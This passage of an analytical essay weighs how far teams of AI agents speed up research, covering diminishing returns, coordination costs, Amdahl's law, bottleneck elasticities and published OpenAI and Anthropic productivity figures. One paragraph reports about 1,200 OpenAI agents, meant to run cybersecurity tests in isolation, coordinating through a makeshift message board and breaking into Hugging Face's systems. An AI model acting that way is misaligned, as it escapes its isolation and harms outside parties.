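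The Navier–Stokes run had a better checker than the mouse-brain study, but a weaker comparison with human work. It would be meaningless to divide the roughly 90 years since Leray's 1934 work on the problem by the run's 88 hours and claim a speed-up of about 9,000. Nobody worked on the problem full time for those 90 years, and the mathematicians of the 1930s lacked tools that their successors developed.

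The work on the Euler equations offers a somewhat better comparison. Buckmaster and Alpöge took about a year, or at most 4,000 person-hours if they worked on nothing else. OpenAI's agents took about 5,000 agent-hours, spread over 50 hours. As with the mouse-brain data, the agents seem to have saved time mainly by working in parallel. The comparison is very rough because the agents proved a stronger result, without an outside force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge also had help from AI models.

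A fair test of the claim of "weeks of work in minutes" would give people and agents the same data and goal, time both, and have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them. This would be fairly easy to do on a sample of the genes in the mouse-brain study. At the researchers' upper estimate of about an hour per gene, a biologist could write reports on 20 of the 1,947 genes in half a week.

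## Why does doubling the number of agents not double the pace of research?

If OpenAI had put 20,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem instead of 10,000, the proof would probably not have arrived in half the time. One reason is that extra agents can't shorten the critical path. Agents also repeat each other's work, spend effort dividing the work and merging the results, and share blind spots when they are copies of one model. The earlier formula for dividing a project leaves out these losses.

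### Where the extra effort goes

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising directions, and each agent picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. A hundred agents will cover about 63 of the directions. Two hundred will cover about 87, so doubling the team adds only 37% to the ground covered. In general, n agents choosing among M directions cover on average

M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

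Several attempts at the same goal can be worthwhile. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) considered when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. These conditions will often hold when cheap agents work on a hard problem. But Nelson was writing about projects that take different approaches, and a second agent that repeats the first one's approach adds much less.

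A coordinator could avoid the repetition by giving each agent its own direction. That adds work, because someone has to choose the directions, notice when one agent's result changes what the others should do, and combine the results. If every agent has to keep up with every other, a team of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to maintain, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. Fred Brooks described this problem in human software teams in 1975, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends the idea to teams of people and AI. A hierarchy needs far fewer links, but each coordinator passes on only a summary, which may leave out something important.

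Blind spots are harder to organise away. Suppose a team decides which direction to pursue by averaging its agents' estimates. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred agents are worth about 4.8 independent judges, and even a million are worth no more than five.

How much the similarity of the copies matters depends on what they are doing. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one reader objected that human researchers bring different ideas and training, while every AI is a clone. The reply was that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel, rather than all trying to improve the accuracy of a single answer. That is right for a thousand separate calculations, but less convincing when the team has to choose its directions or check its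 own results, because an idea that one copy misses, the others are likely to miss too.

### The standard formula

Economists usually combine these losses in a single exponent, λ (lambda):

pace of progress ∝ E^λ

Here E is research effort, the number of researchers adjusted for their ability. If λ is one, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of effort, so a hundred times the effort gives ten times the pace, and doubling the effort raises the pace by 41%.

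| Research effort multiplied by | Pace if λ = 1 | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 100 times | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 10 times |

The last column matches Aschenbrenner's forecast that about a million times the research effort would make progress ten times as fast. That exponent of one sixth is very low, but it also reflects every other bottleneck.

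The exponent describes what happens when more people work at the same time. Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, and economists represent this separately with a second parameter, β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the full version as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of the technology and dA/dt is how fast it improves. Measuring λ is difficult partly because the two effects occur together in historical data. A field that hires more researchers each year is also using up its easier ideas.

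The available estimates for AI research don't show diminishing returns to adding researchers. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates for three subfields in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and got a λ of 1.40. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, as if each newcomer made the others more productive. But computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so better-equipped experiments may account for some of the progress credited to people. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people named on published papers, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. The figure is therefore weak evidence that extra agents would bring more than proportional gains. Still, there is no measured value below one for AI research, so forecasters have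 to assume one. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, list diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate assumption.

### A ceiling set by today's tools

Even with a low λ, the formula implies that a big enough research team can make progress as fast as anyone likes. The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right.

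Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Until they have one, additional engineers soon have nothing useful to do.

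Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. The simulator is one example, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents is another. In a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell mentioned language, writing and the internet as earlier inventions that made it easier for people to work together. OpenAI's use of Codex to pass ideas between groups of agents during the Navier–Stokes run also seems to count.

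In the model, the scarcer of two things limits research: the effort available, E, or the effort that current tools can put to use, which we can call P. In its simplest form,

pace of progress ∝ min(E, P)^λ

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough tools to keep 10,000 busy. If it replaces its researchers with 100,000 AI researchers of the same ability, the standard formula with λ at 0.5 predicts ten times the pace. If the tools set a ceiling of 10,000 useful researchers, the pace rises to only 3.2 times the original. Doubling the workforce to 200,000 would not speed up research further until the laboratory had better tools.

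Trammell gives two reasons why adding agents can speed up AI research only so much. Agents must coordinate, and experiments take time because many of their computations depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but don't shorten any of them. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory to distinguish computational problems that can't be divided efficiently among parallel processors. A laboratory also can't avoid these sequential steps by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each with only two possible values, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

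The existence of a ceiling is hard to dispute, but its height is much less certain. Chan and colleagues, who think AI research could speed up enormously, warn that economists have checked such formulas only against growth of a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill likewise doubt that the standard model works far outside the range of past data. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. If so, we can learn little from history about where the ceiling is, and it could be at ten thousand agents or ten billion.

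The ceiling also moves. Better AI could increase the research workforce, which could then produce still better AI. In this feedback loop, the ceiling's growth matters more than its starting height. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the table illustrates with invented numbers for a technology whose performance doubled every 12 months before automation.

| How fast the ceiling rises | Result | Next three doublings take, in months |
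|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the AI workforce | No binding limit, so the usual forecasts stand | 4, 2, 1 |
| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than the technology itself | Progress still explodes, but later | 4, 3, 2.25 |
| Only fast enough to support steady growth | Growth is faster than before but stops accelerating | 4, 4, 4 |

Progress is still fast in the last case. A technology that doubles every four months improves eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and argues mainly that forecasts of one, especially of when it will happen, are missing a number they need.

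### Experiments on the structure of teams

The most careful comparison of team structures is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repairs and planning in the game Minecraft. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divided the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, all the agents discussed the problem with each other. A hybrid team had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, team and task set.

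| | Financial analysis: average score | Minecraft planning: average score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 57% |
| Independent team | about 55% | 17% |
| Centralised team | 63% | 28% |
| Decentralised team | 61% | 33% |
| Hybrid team | 60% | 35% |

Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can study regulatory filings while another searches the news. The planning tasks involve steps that depend on each other. To make a wall from blocks of diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting assignment was necessary. Some of the loss therefore came from dividing work that one agent should have done alone, which a better coordinator would have avoided.

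The effects were smaller on the other tasks. In web research, discussion among agents raised the score from 32% to 35%, while independent teams scored about a third lower than a single agent. Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at software repairs. Across the tasks, using a team tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%, because there was less room for improvement and coordination required as much work as before. Better models may therefore benefit less from teamwork on today's tasks, though they will also be used for harder ones.

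Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The lower figure for coordinated teams still suggests that it helps to have somebody check the work before combining it.

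The experiment provides limited evidence about doubling because teams and single agents had the same maximum number of steps in total. It shows what happens when a fixed amount of effort is split up, but shows little about the effect of adding effort. It also measured success rather than speed. The best models it compared, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's, although the preferred structures were similar on newer models tested afterwards.

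A November 2026 study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), varied the number of agents building software applications. The tokens used by each agent fell at first as the team grew, reached a minimum at about eight agents, and then rose. The team's total kept increasing. A simple calculation produces the same pattern. If a job takes W tokens and each agent spends c tokens keeping up with each colleague, then

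tokens per agent = W/n + c(n − 1)

The finishing time is lowest when n is the square root of W/c, so eight agents is the best team size when the job is 64 times as large as the work of keeping up with one colleague. Eight agents writing at equal speed would then finish about 4.3 times as fast as one, while using nearly twice as many tokens. Sixteen agents would take longer than eight. The study measured tokens, not finishing times, so these speeds are only what the formula implies.

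Teams of more than eight agents can still be useful. The 1,946 agents in the mouse-brain project could work productively because they had little need to consult each other. Large groups can also sometimes coordinate without a channel designed for it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. We can't tell from this incident how much effort the group wasted.

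### Could AI teams lose less than human ones?

Human teams may be a poor guide to the losses from adding agents, because copies of an agent need no training and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell accepts that replacing human researchers with AI could therefore bring a large one-time jump in the number who can work together usefully. But this would only raise the limit, and a fast-growing population of agents could reach the new one.

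In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell went further, suggesting that a fixed λ could be too pessimistic. People communicate slowly, so they only faintly understand each other's part in a big project. An AI developer might be able to replace four workers with one integrated mind four times as large, which would remove many of the handovers. That leaves open whether such a mind would do as much research as the four workers.

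Human researchers also become divided when some leave a laboratory to found competitors, because rival firms keep secrets or repeat each other's work. AI models presumably won't leave to do this. Trammell notes that some economic models predict a very large benefit to technology from removing this kind of competition. But the benefit would be limited to work inside one company unless the companies that own the AI models also stopped competing.

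A lack of diversity is currently a weakness of AI teams. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so with enough investment developers might make a team more varied than any human one. Instant sharing could undermine that variety, because agents that read everything their colleagues write may soon pursue the same ideas. A good team might therefore keep some groups apart, as OpenAI did when it had groups pursue opposite answers to the Navier–Stokes question.

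The most serious objection to a pessimistic conclusion is that each agent could become a better researcher. An agent that can tell which experiments are worth running needs fewer successive rounds of trial and error. Chan and colleagues point out that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius, which favours improving agents over making more copies. If the quality of agents rose quickly, a ceiling on the number of useful agents would limit progress much less.

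### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. One candidate is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Researchers could see how large a group can get before its agents mostly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. For example, if ten times as many agents made twice as much progress, λ would be about 0.3 over that range.

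A larger team will use up the easy improvements sooner and then face harder ones, so its gains would shrink even if it coordinated perfectly. An experiment could account for this by comparing how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same milestone from the same starting point.

Trammell wrote in July that researchers had barely studied the question. METR (2026) came fairly close to it that month by comparing progress on the speedrun with spending. It estimated that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and reported preliminary runs by AI agents. METR aims to find the budget above which people are more cost-effective than AI. This is a different quantity from Trammell's, because a larger budget can pay for a longer run as well as for more agents, and only adding agents tests how well they work in parallel.

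A large team could have found the speedrun contest's past improvements all at the same time if they were independent of each other, but not if each depended on the last. In April, METR (2026) sorted the contest's records by how deep each idea was and where it came from, which helps but doesn't directly show which ideas depended on which. The individual records seem to be a mixture. Contestants could probably have switched to a faster software library at almost any point, but another record came from lowering a setting from 30 to 15, which nobody could have done before the setting existed.

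## How much can one slow step hold back the rest?

Better coordination would let more agents work on a project at once, but it wouldn't speed up the steps that agents can't do. In the footbridge project, the calculations took 2 of the 50 weeks, so doing them 100 times as fast hardly brought the opening day forward. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule:

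speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that goes faster, and s is the speed-up of that share. If f is 0.5, the total speed-up cannot exceed 2, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. If f is 0.9 and s is 100, a 100-hour job takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of about 9. Even infinitely fast agents would raise the speed-up only to 10.

The speed-up depends heavily on the last few per cent of the work. With s still at 100, raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the speed-up from 9 to 50. Two forecasters who agree about how fast agents are could still predict speed-ups that differ fivefold, because one thinks 10% of the work will stay slow and the other thinks 1%. This share is the number in the title of a LessWrong essay, *AI's most important number has never been measured*.

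Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies the law to AI agents, treating the part of a task that needs new human thought as the part that never speeds up. It also mentions a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. The bridge office, for example, could compare more designs. How much that helps depends on whether extra calculations can make up for a shortage of everything else.

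### When one step can stand in for another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. They often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which is a kind of average. For two equally important steps, it is

output = (½·a^ρ + ½·b^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a and b are the amounts of each step compared with before, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. When σ is high, the formula behaves like an ordinary average, and plenty of one step pulls the result up. When σ is below one, the result stays closer to the smaller of the two numbers.

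Suppose nine of the office's 18 engineers design bridges and the other nine check the designs. Suppose agents then make each designer eight times as productive.

| How well designing makes up for checking | Elasticity | Output if staff stay where they are | Output if staff can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Infinite | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| Partly | 1 | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
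| Not at all | 0 | No change | 1.8 times |

The bottom row is realistic if every design needs a full check. The nine checkers can approve no more bridges than before, so the extra designs pile up. If the office moves seven designers to checking, the two who remain produce as much as 16 used to, and the 16 checkers can keep up with them. Output then rises by a factor of 16/9, or about 1.8.

Amdahl's law gives the same answer for f = 0.5 and s = 8. It therefore assumes that people can move to the slow step, and the speed-up is smaller if they can't. For example, a bridge designer may be able to check a colleague's design, but can't approve it for the town.

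### Research as a set of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones applies this kind of average to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). His model divides research into many tasks, from choosing a question to operating an instrument. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. Progress depends on how many of the tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how easily one task makes up for another. The model assumes a laboratory with a fixed budget that shifts money towards whatever is holding it back.

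Jones's main case uses an elasticity of 0.5. An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was below one in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. But that study compared teams of different people, so the result may not apply to machines.

If AI becomes infinitely productive at everything it does and the elasticity is 0.5, the largest possible speed-up is 1/u², where u is the share of the original budget spent on tasks that AI doesn't improve. Under Amdahl's law it would be 1/u. Jones's limit is higher because a laboratory can do far more of the tasks that AI improves, which partly makes up for the scarcity of the others. The table uses Jones's assumption that machines and other non-labour costs take a third of the budget.

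| What AI does infinitely well | Budget share left (u) | Limit in Jones's model | Limit under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |
| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 | 4.3 |

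In the last row, which combines two of Jones's cases, AI has taken over nearly all the human work in a laboratory, but half of the machine budget still goes on things like centrifuges, telescopes and buildings. These make up only a sixth of the original budget, yet they lower the limit from 225 to 18.

For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however well it did them. If it took over 60%, it would also need to make research machines about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80%, about ten times. So the millions of AI geniuses Amodei describes would not deliver a tenfold speed-up in a field where more than half of the human tasks can't be done on a computer.

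Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence about machines that do one task superbly, but weaker evidence about AGI, which by definition can do nearly all intellectual tasks. Jones accepts that the gain could be enormous in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is intellectual.

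Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, looks at a task that might stay with people for longer, the judgement of whoever leads the research. Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, writes a laboratory's output as

output = C^(1−β) · X^β

where C is the leader's judgement, which stays fixed, and X is execution, meaning experiments, code, data collection and proofs. With β at the paper's benchmark of 0.6, ten times as much execution gives about four times the output.

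Fourie is mainly interested in how many people such a laboratory would employ. Cheaper execution makes it worth taking on more work, which calls for more staff, but AI also does a larger share of that work. Fourie proves that team size can rise and then fall, but can't rise again. If an AI system costs a tenth as much as a person for the same task, the team is largest when AI does about 93% of the execution. If people must keep doing more than about 7% of it, the team only grows.

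The model predicts that teams in the most automatable fields, such as number theory and theoretical computer science, will reach their largest size between 2026 and 2030 if researchers adopt AI almost completely. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through the end of 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper. This is consistent with the model, since few researchers used coding agents in that period. Even if the forecast is confirmed, we would learn who does the research but little about how fast it goes. The most important possibility for AGI is that AI could supply the judgement as well, and the model assumes that it can't.

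### From eight times the code to how much more research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code per person per day to its shared codebase as they did before 2025. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Researchers have tried to use the figure to measure the effect of bottlenecks, and Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR asked how much more research it implies.

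Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. At an elasticity of one, eight times the code then means √8, or about 2.8 times, as much research per person. In the bridge office the answer changed a lot with the elasticity, but here it hardly changes:

| Elasticity | Implied speed-up of an hour's coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research per person |
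|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Agents made each bridge designer eight times as productive per hour, whereas Anthropic's figure counts all the code that people chose to produce. If extra code were of little use, researchers would have spent less time on it, so coding would have had to become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much, leaving them plenty of time for other work. If extra code were very useful, they would have spent most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up would have produced the same increase.

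On these assumptions, the eightfold rise also rules out fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double the time they spent on everything else, so with fixed proportions they would need at most twice as much code. Kwa infers that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding affects the estimate much more. The gain is about 1.9 times if that share was 30%, and about 4.3 times if it was 70%. Kwa's figure of 50% is roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable.

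The calculation also holds only if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for that, and for the likelihood that AI helps most with unimportant code, and gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the true increase in useful code could be nearer 2.5 times, which would make the gain about 1.6 times. Rush still finds a doubling plausible but objects to concluding so much from a single measure.

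In the comments, one reader questioned Kwa's assumption that researchers divide their time in the way that is best for research. The reader pointed out that someone sure that code can't make up for other work could instead conclude that people are writing too much code. The same reader suspected that most of the new code goes into products, which may be good business without advancing research. Another reader, who writes software with agents, can now test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

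Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and the objections make a figure below 2 quite possible. AI research as a whole also speeds up by less than research per person does, because experiments need computing power. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt to convert a gain of 2.83 per researcher into about 1.8 overall. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's later assessment, which put the recent acceleration at Anthropic at about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

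### Why the bottleneck moves

A research project might need 80 hours of execution and 20 hours of judgement, which means choosing the problem, deciding what to try and checking the results. If agents do the execution 20 times as fast, it takes four hours and the whole project takes 24. Judgement then takes up five sixths of the time, up from a fifth. Doubling the agents' speed again would save two hours, while halving the time for judgement would save ten.

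Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once engineers produced more code. Its staff also have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can follow up. Academic researchers report the same problem. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey by Google and MIT FutureTech in which 637 researchers estimated that AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. One researcher's account, *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, explains that AI makes it easy to start projects and see which look promising, but leaves hardly any more time to finish them.

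When hypotheses take almost no effort to generate, any sensible laboratory will have more than it can test. This backlog doesn't prove that discovery has stalled, because the laboratory may be testing better hypotheses than before. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), by Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives an example of how this might work. Agents propose 10,000 materials for use in extreme conditions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but the measuring instrument's schedule has room for only two. If the agents proposed 100,000 materials, the laboratory would still get two measurements, though perhaps of better materials.

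In mathematics, computers can check proofs, so the slow step is starting to be understanding them. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes the GRH Polymath project, in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from a computer-verified proof that nobody yet understands. Slow understanding holds back progress only if people need to understand one result before anyone can build on it, and agents might be able to build on it without waiting.

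### Could the slow steps speed up too?

Choosing and checking are intellectual work, so AGI should be able to do much of both, and a forecast that treats today's bottleneck as permanent will be too pessimistic. If agents did three quarters of the judgement in the 100-hour project, again at 20 times human speed, the project would take under ten hours instead of 24.

There is some evidence that this is beginning. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a test on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which engineers had missed. Anthropic also asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion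 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models seem useful for catching mistakes, but a researcher who always followed their advice would often give up a good idea for a worse one.

Laboratories can also redesign a slow step. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Lean, which made checking proofs much less work, and suggests that AI could help clinical trials find suitable patients faster. If agents are cheap to run, laboratories can also develop every candidate design instead of choosing one first, provided that a simulation reliably shows which is best.

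Skipping the checks is riskier. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses "verification debt" to mean relying on results before anyone has fully established the grounds for them. Such results may well be true, but if one turns out to be false, people may have to redo everything that depends on it, as with the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October.

DeBardeleben accepts that agents will make choosing and checking easier, but expects lasting limits from things that reasoning can't supply, such as measurements nobody has made and a person to answer for the decision to run a dangerous experiment. This is convincing for a national laboratory, but it applies less to AI research, where agents can run most of the tests on a computer if they have enough computing power.

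Records of how researchers spend their time would help to show how much one slow step holds back the rest, and OpenAI has begun to report such data for its own researchers. If Anthropic's researchers now spend about 17% of their time coding, Kwa's table suggests that code is a poor substitute for their other work, whereas 83% would suggest that it is a good one. It would also help to know whether the queues for review and testing are still growing, and how long it takes to get from an idea to a confirmed result.

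An experiment would be better still. Jones proposes dividing a piece of research into tasks and varying the effort spent on each. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, already splits the work into 8,316 parts that can be graded separately. Researchers could give several teams the same agents but different amounts of expert help with checking, then count how many results hold up. If doubling the checking nearly doubled the number of sound results, while doubling the number of agents added almost none, checking would be the bottleneck. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show how long checking remained the bottleneck.

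## How much faster have the AI laboratories become?

By the best outside estimate, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. Activity inside the laboratories grew much more. Anthropic's engineers add eight times as much code per person as they used to, and OpenAI's researchers went from hardly using agents to running them for more hours than they work themselves. Both companies have published figures this year on their own research, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records. The main dispute is about how much of the acceleration comes from AI agents and how much from new training methods or extra computing power.

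### Agents at work in OpenAI's research teams

OpenAI published its first set of figures in September. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, at the prices customers pay. According to Willison's description of the chart behind this figure, spending was near zero in February, reached about $50 a day by April and $150 by June, and then rose to about $600 by late August. At the 90th percentile the figure was over $7,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers now use up to $23,000 a day.

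These sums are a poor measure of what the work is worth. OpenAI generates the tokens itself, presumably for less than it charges customers, and its researchers don't pay for them personally. Spending can also rise because people switch to a more expensive model.

OpenAI also compared the agents' total running time with the working time of its research staff. Before June, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, regardless of what it achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the count includes helper agents launched by other agents.

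For someone who works 40 hours a week, that is 124 agent-hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so OpenAI was running, on average, less than one agent around the clock for each researcher, far fewer than the thousands in the teams that worked on mouse brains and Navier–Stokes. The figure can't be converted into human work without knowing what the agents did. If every agent worked usefully at 20 times human speed, each researcher would get 62 extra days of work every day, which nobody at OpenAI claims.

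The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so some of this rise would probably have happened without agents.

The agents' work also became more varied. OpenAI sorted their tokens by research activity, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, agents used most of their tokens on code. By August, they were also giving a lot of technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens.

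The effect of the technical help is easier to interpret than the token counts. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. The change is small, but a researcher with a broken experiment often can't continue without an answer, so quicker answers let the work finish sooner.

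### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI published a second set of figures on 18 November, with estimates of how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

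The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Some of the gap may exist because monitoring mostly involves noticing that something has gone wrong, while serving code has to run fast and fit into a large existing system.

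To estimate how much time such success rates would save, suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed.

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Researcher's time, on average | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
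| 79% (the rate for monitoring) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

In March, checking would have used up most of the benefit. By October the saving was substantial, though still far below the 10- or 100-fold speed-ups in the boldest forecasts. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a researcher whose agent gets stuck can often give it a hint instead of starting again. In OpenAI's September analysis, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

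OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, whereas METR found a 27-hour time horizon for the best public models, but the two tests are quite different. Unlike METR's tasks, a researcher's request may depend on things that nobody has written down. OpenAI's figure also excludes any success in which a person had to step in. The lower figures are probably the better guide to what agents will do in a working laboratory.

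These figures are still rough. In the September analysis, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The human times are also estimates. The Rundown AI describes the tasks as delegated, which means researchers chose what to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% therefore understates the improvement if researchers now trust agents with harder tasks of the same length, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to avoid.

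### Who leads the work at Anthropic?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three things: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies allocate their computing power. For the first, Anthropic uses an index of how much of the research is led by its AI model, Claude. By this index, Claude led 26% of the research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

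Leading research is much closer to what AGI would do than writing code under direction, so this is a striking change in six months. But any such share depends on how the index divides and weights the work. Suppose people lead 74 projects that take a week each and Claude leads 26 that take a day each. Claude's share is 26% if every project counts equally, but under 7% if the index counts working days.

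Claude's 26% share also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If people did as much research as before and Claude's work was additional, the total would be 35% higher. If Claude only took over work that people used to lead, and they spent the freed time checking it, the share would be the same but the total might not rise.

None of the measures so far shows the pace of discovery. In an AI laboratory, a discovery might be a training method that produces a better model from the same computing power. A group that used to test ten ideas a month, of which one worked, might test 40 with agents. Suppose the extra 30 are ideas it would once have rejected as unpromising, and only one in 60 such ideas works. Experiments have then quadrupled, and code and agent-hours have probably grown even more, but discoveries have risen only from 1 to 1.5 a month. Finding out whether something like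 this has happened requires looking at the models the laboratory produces.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

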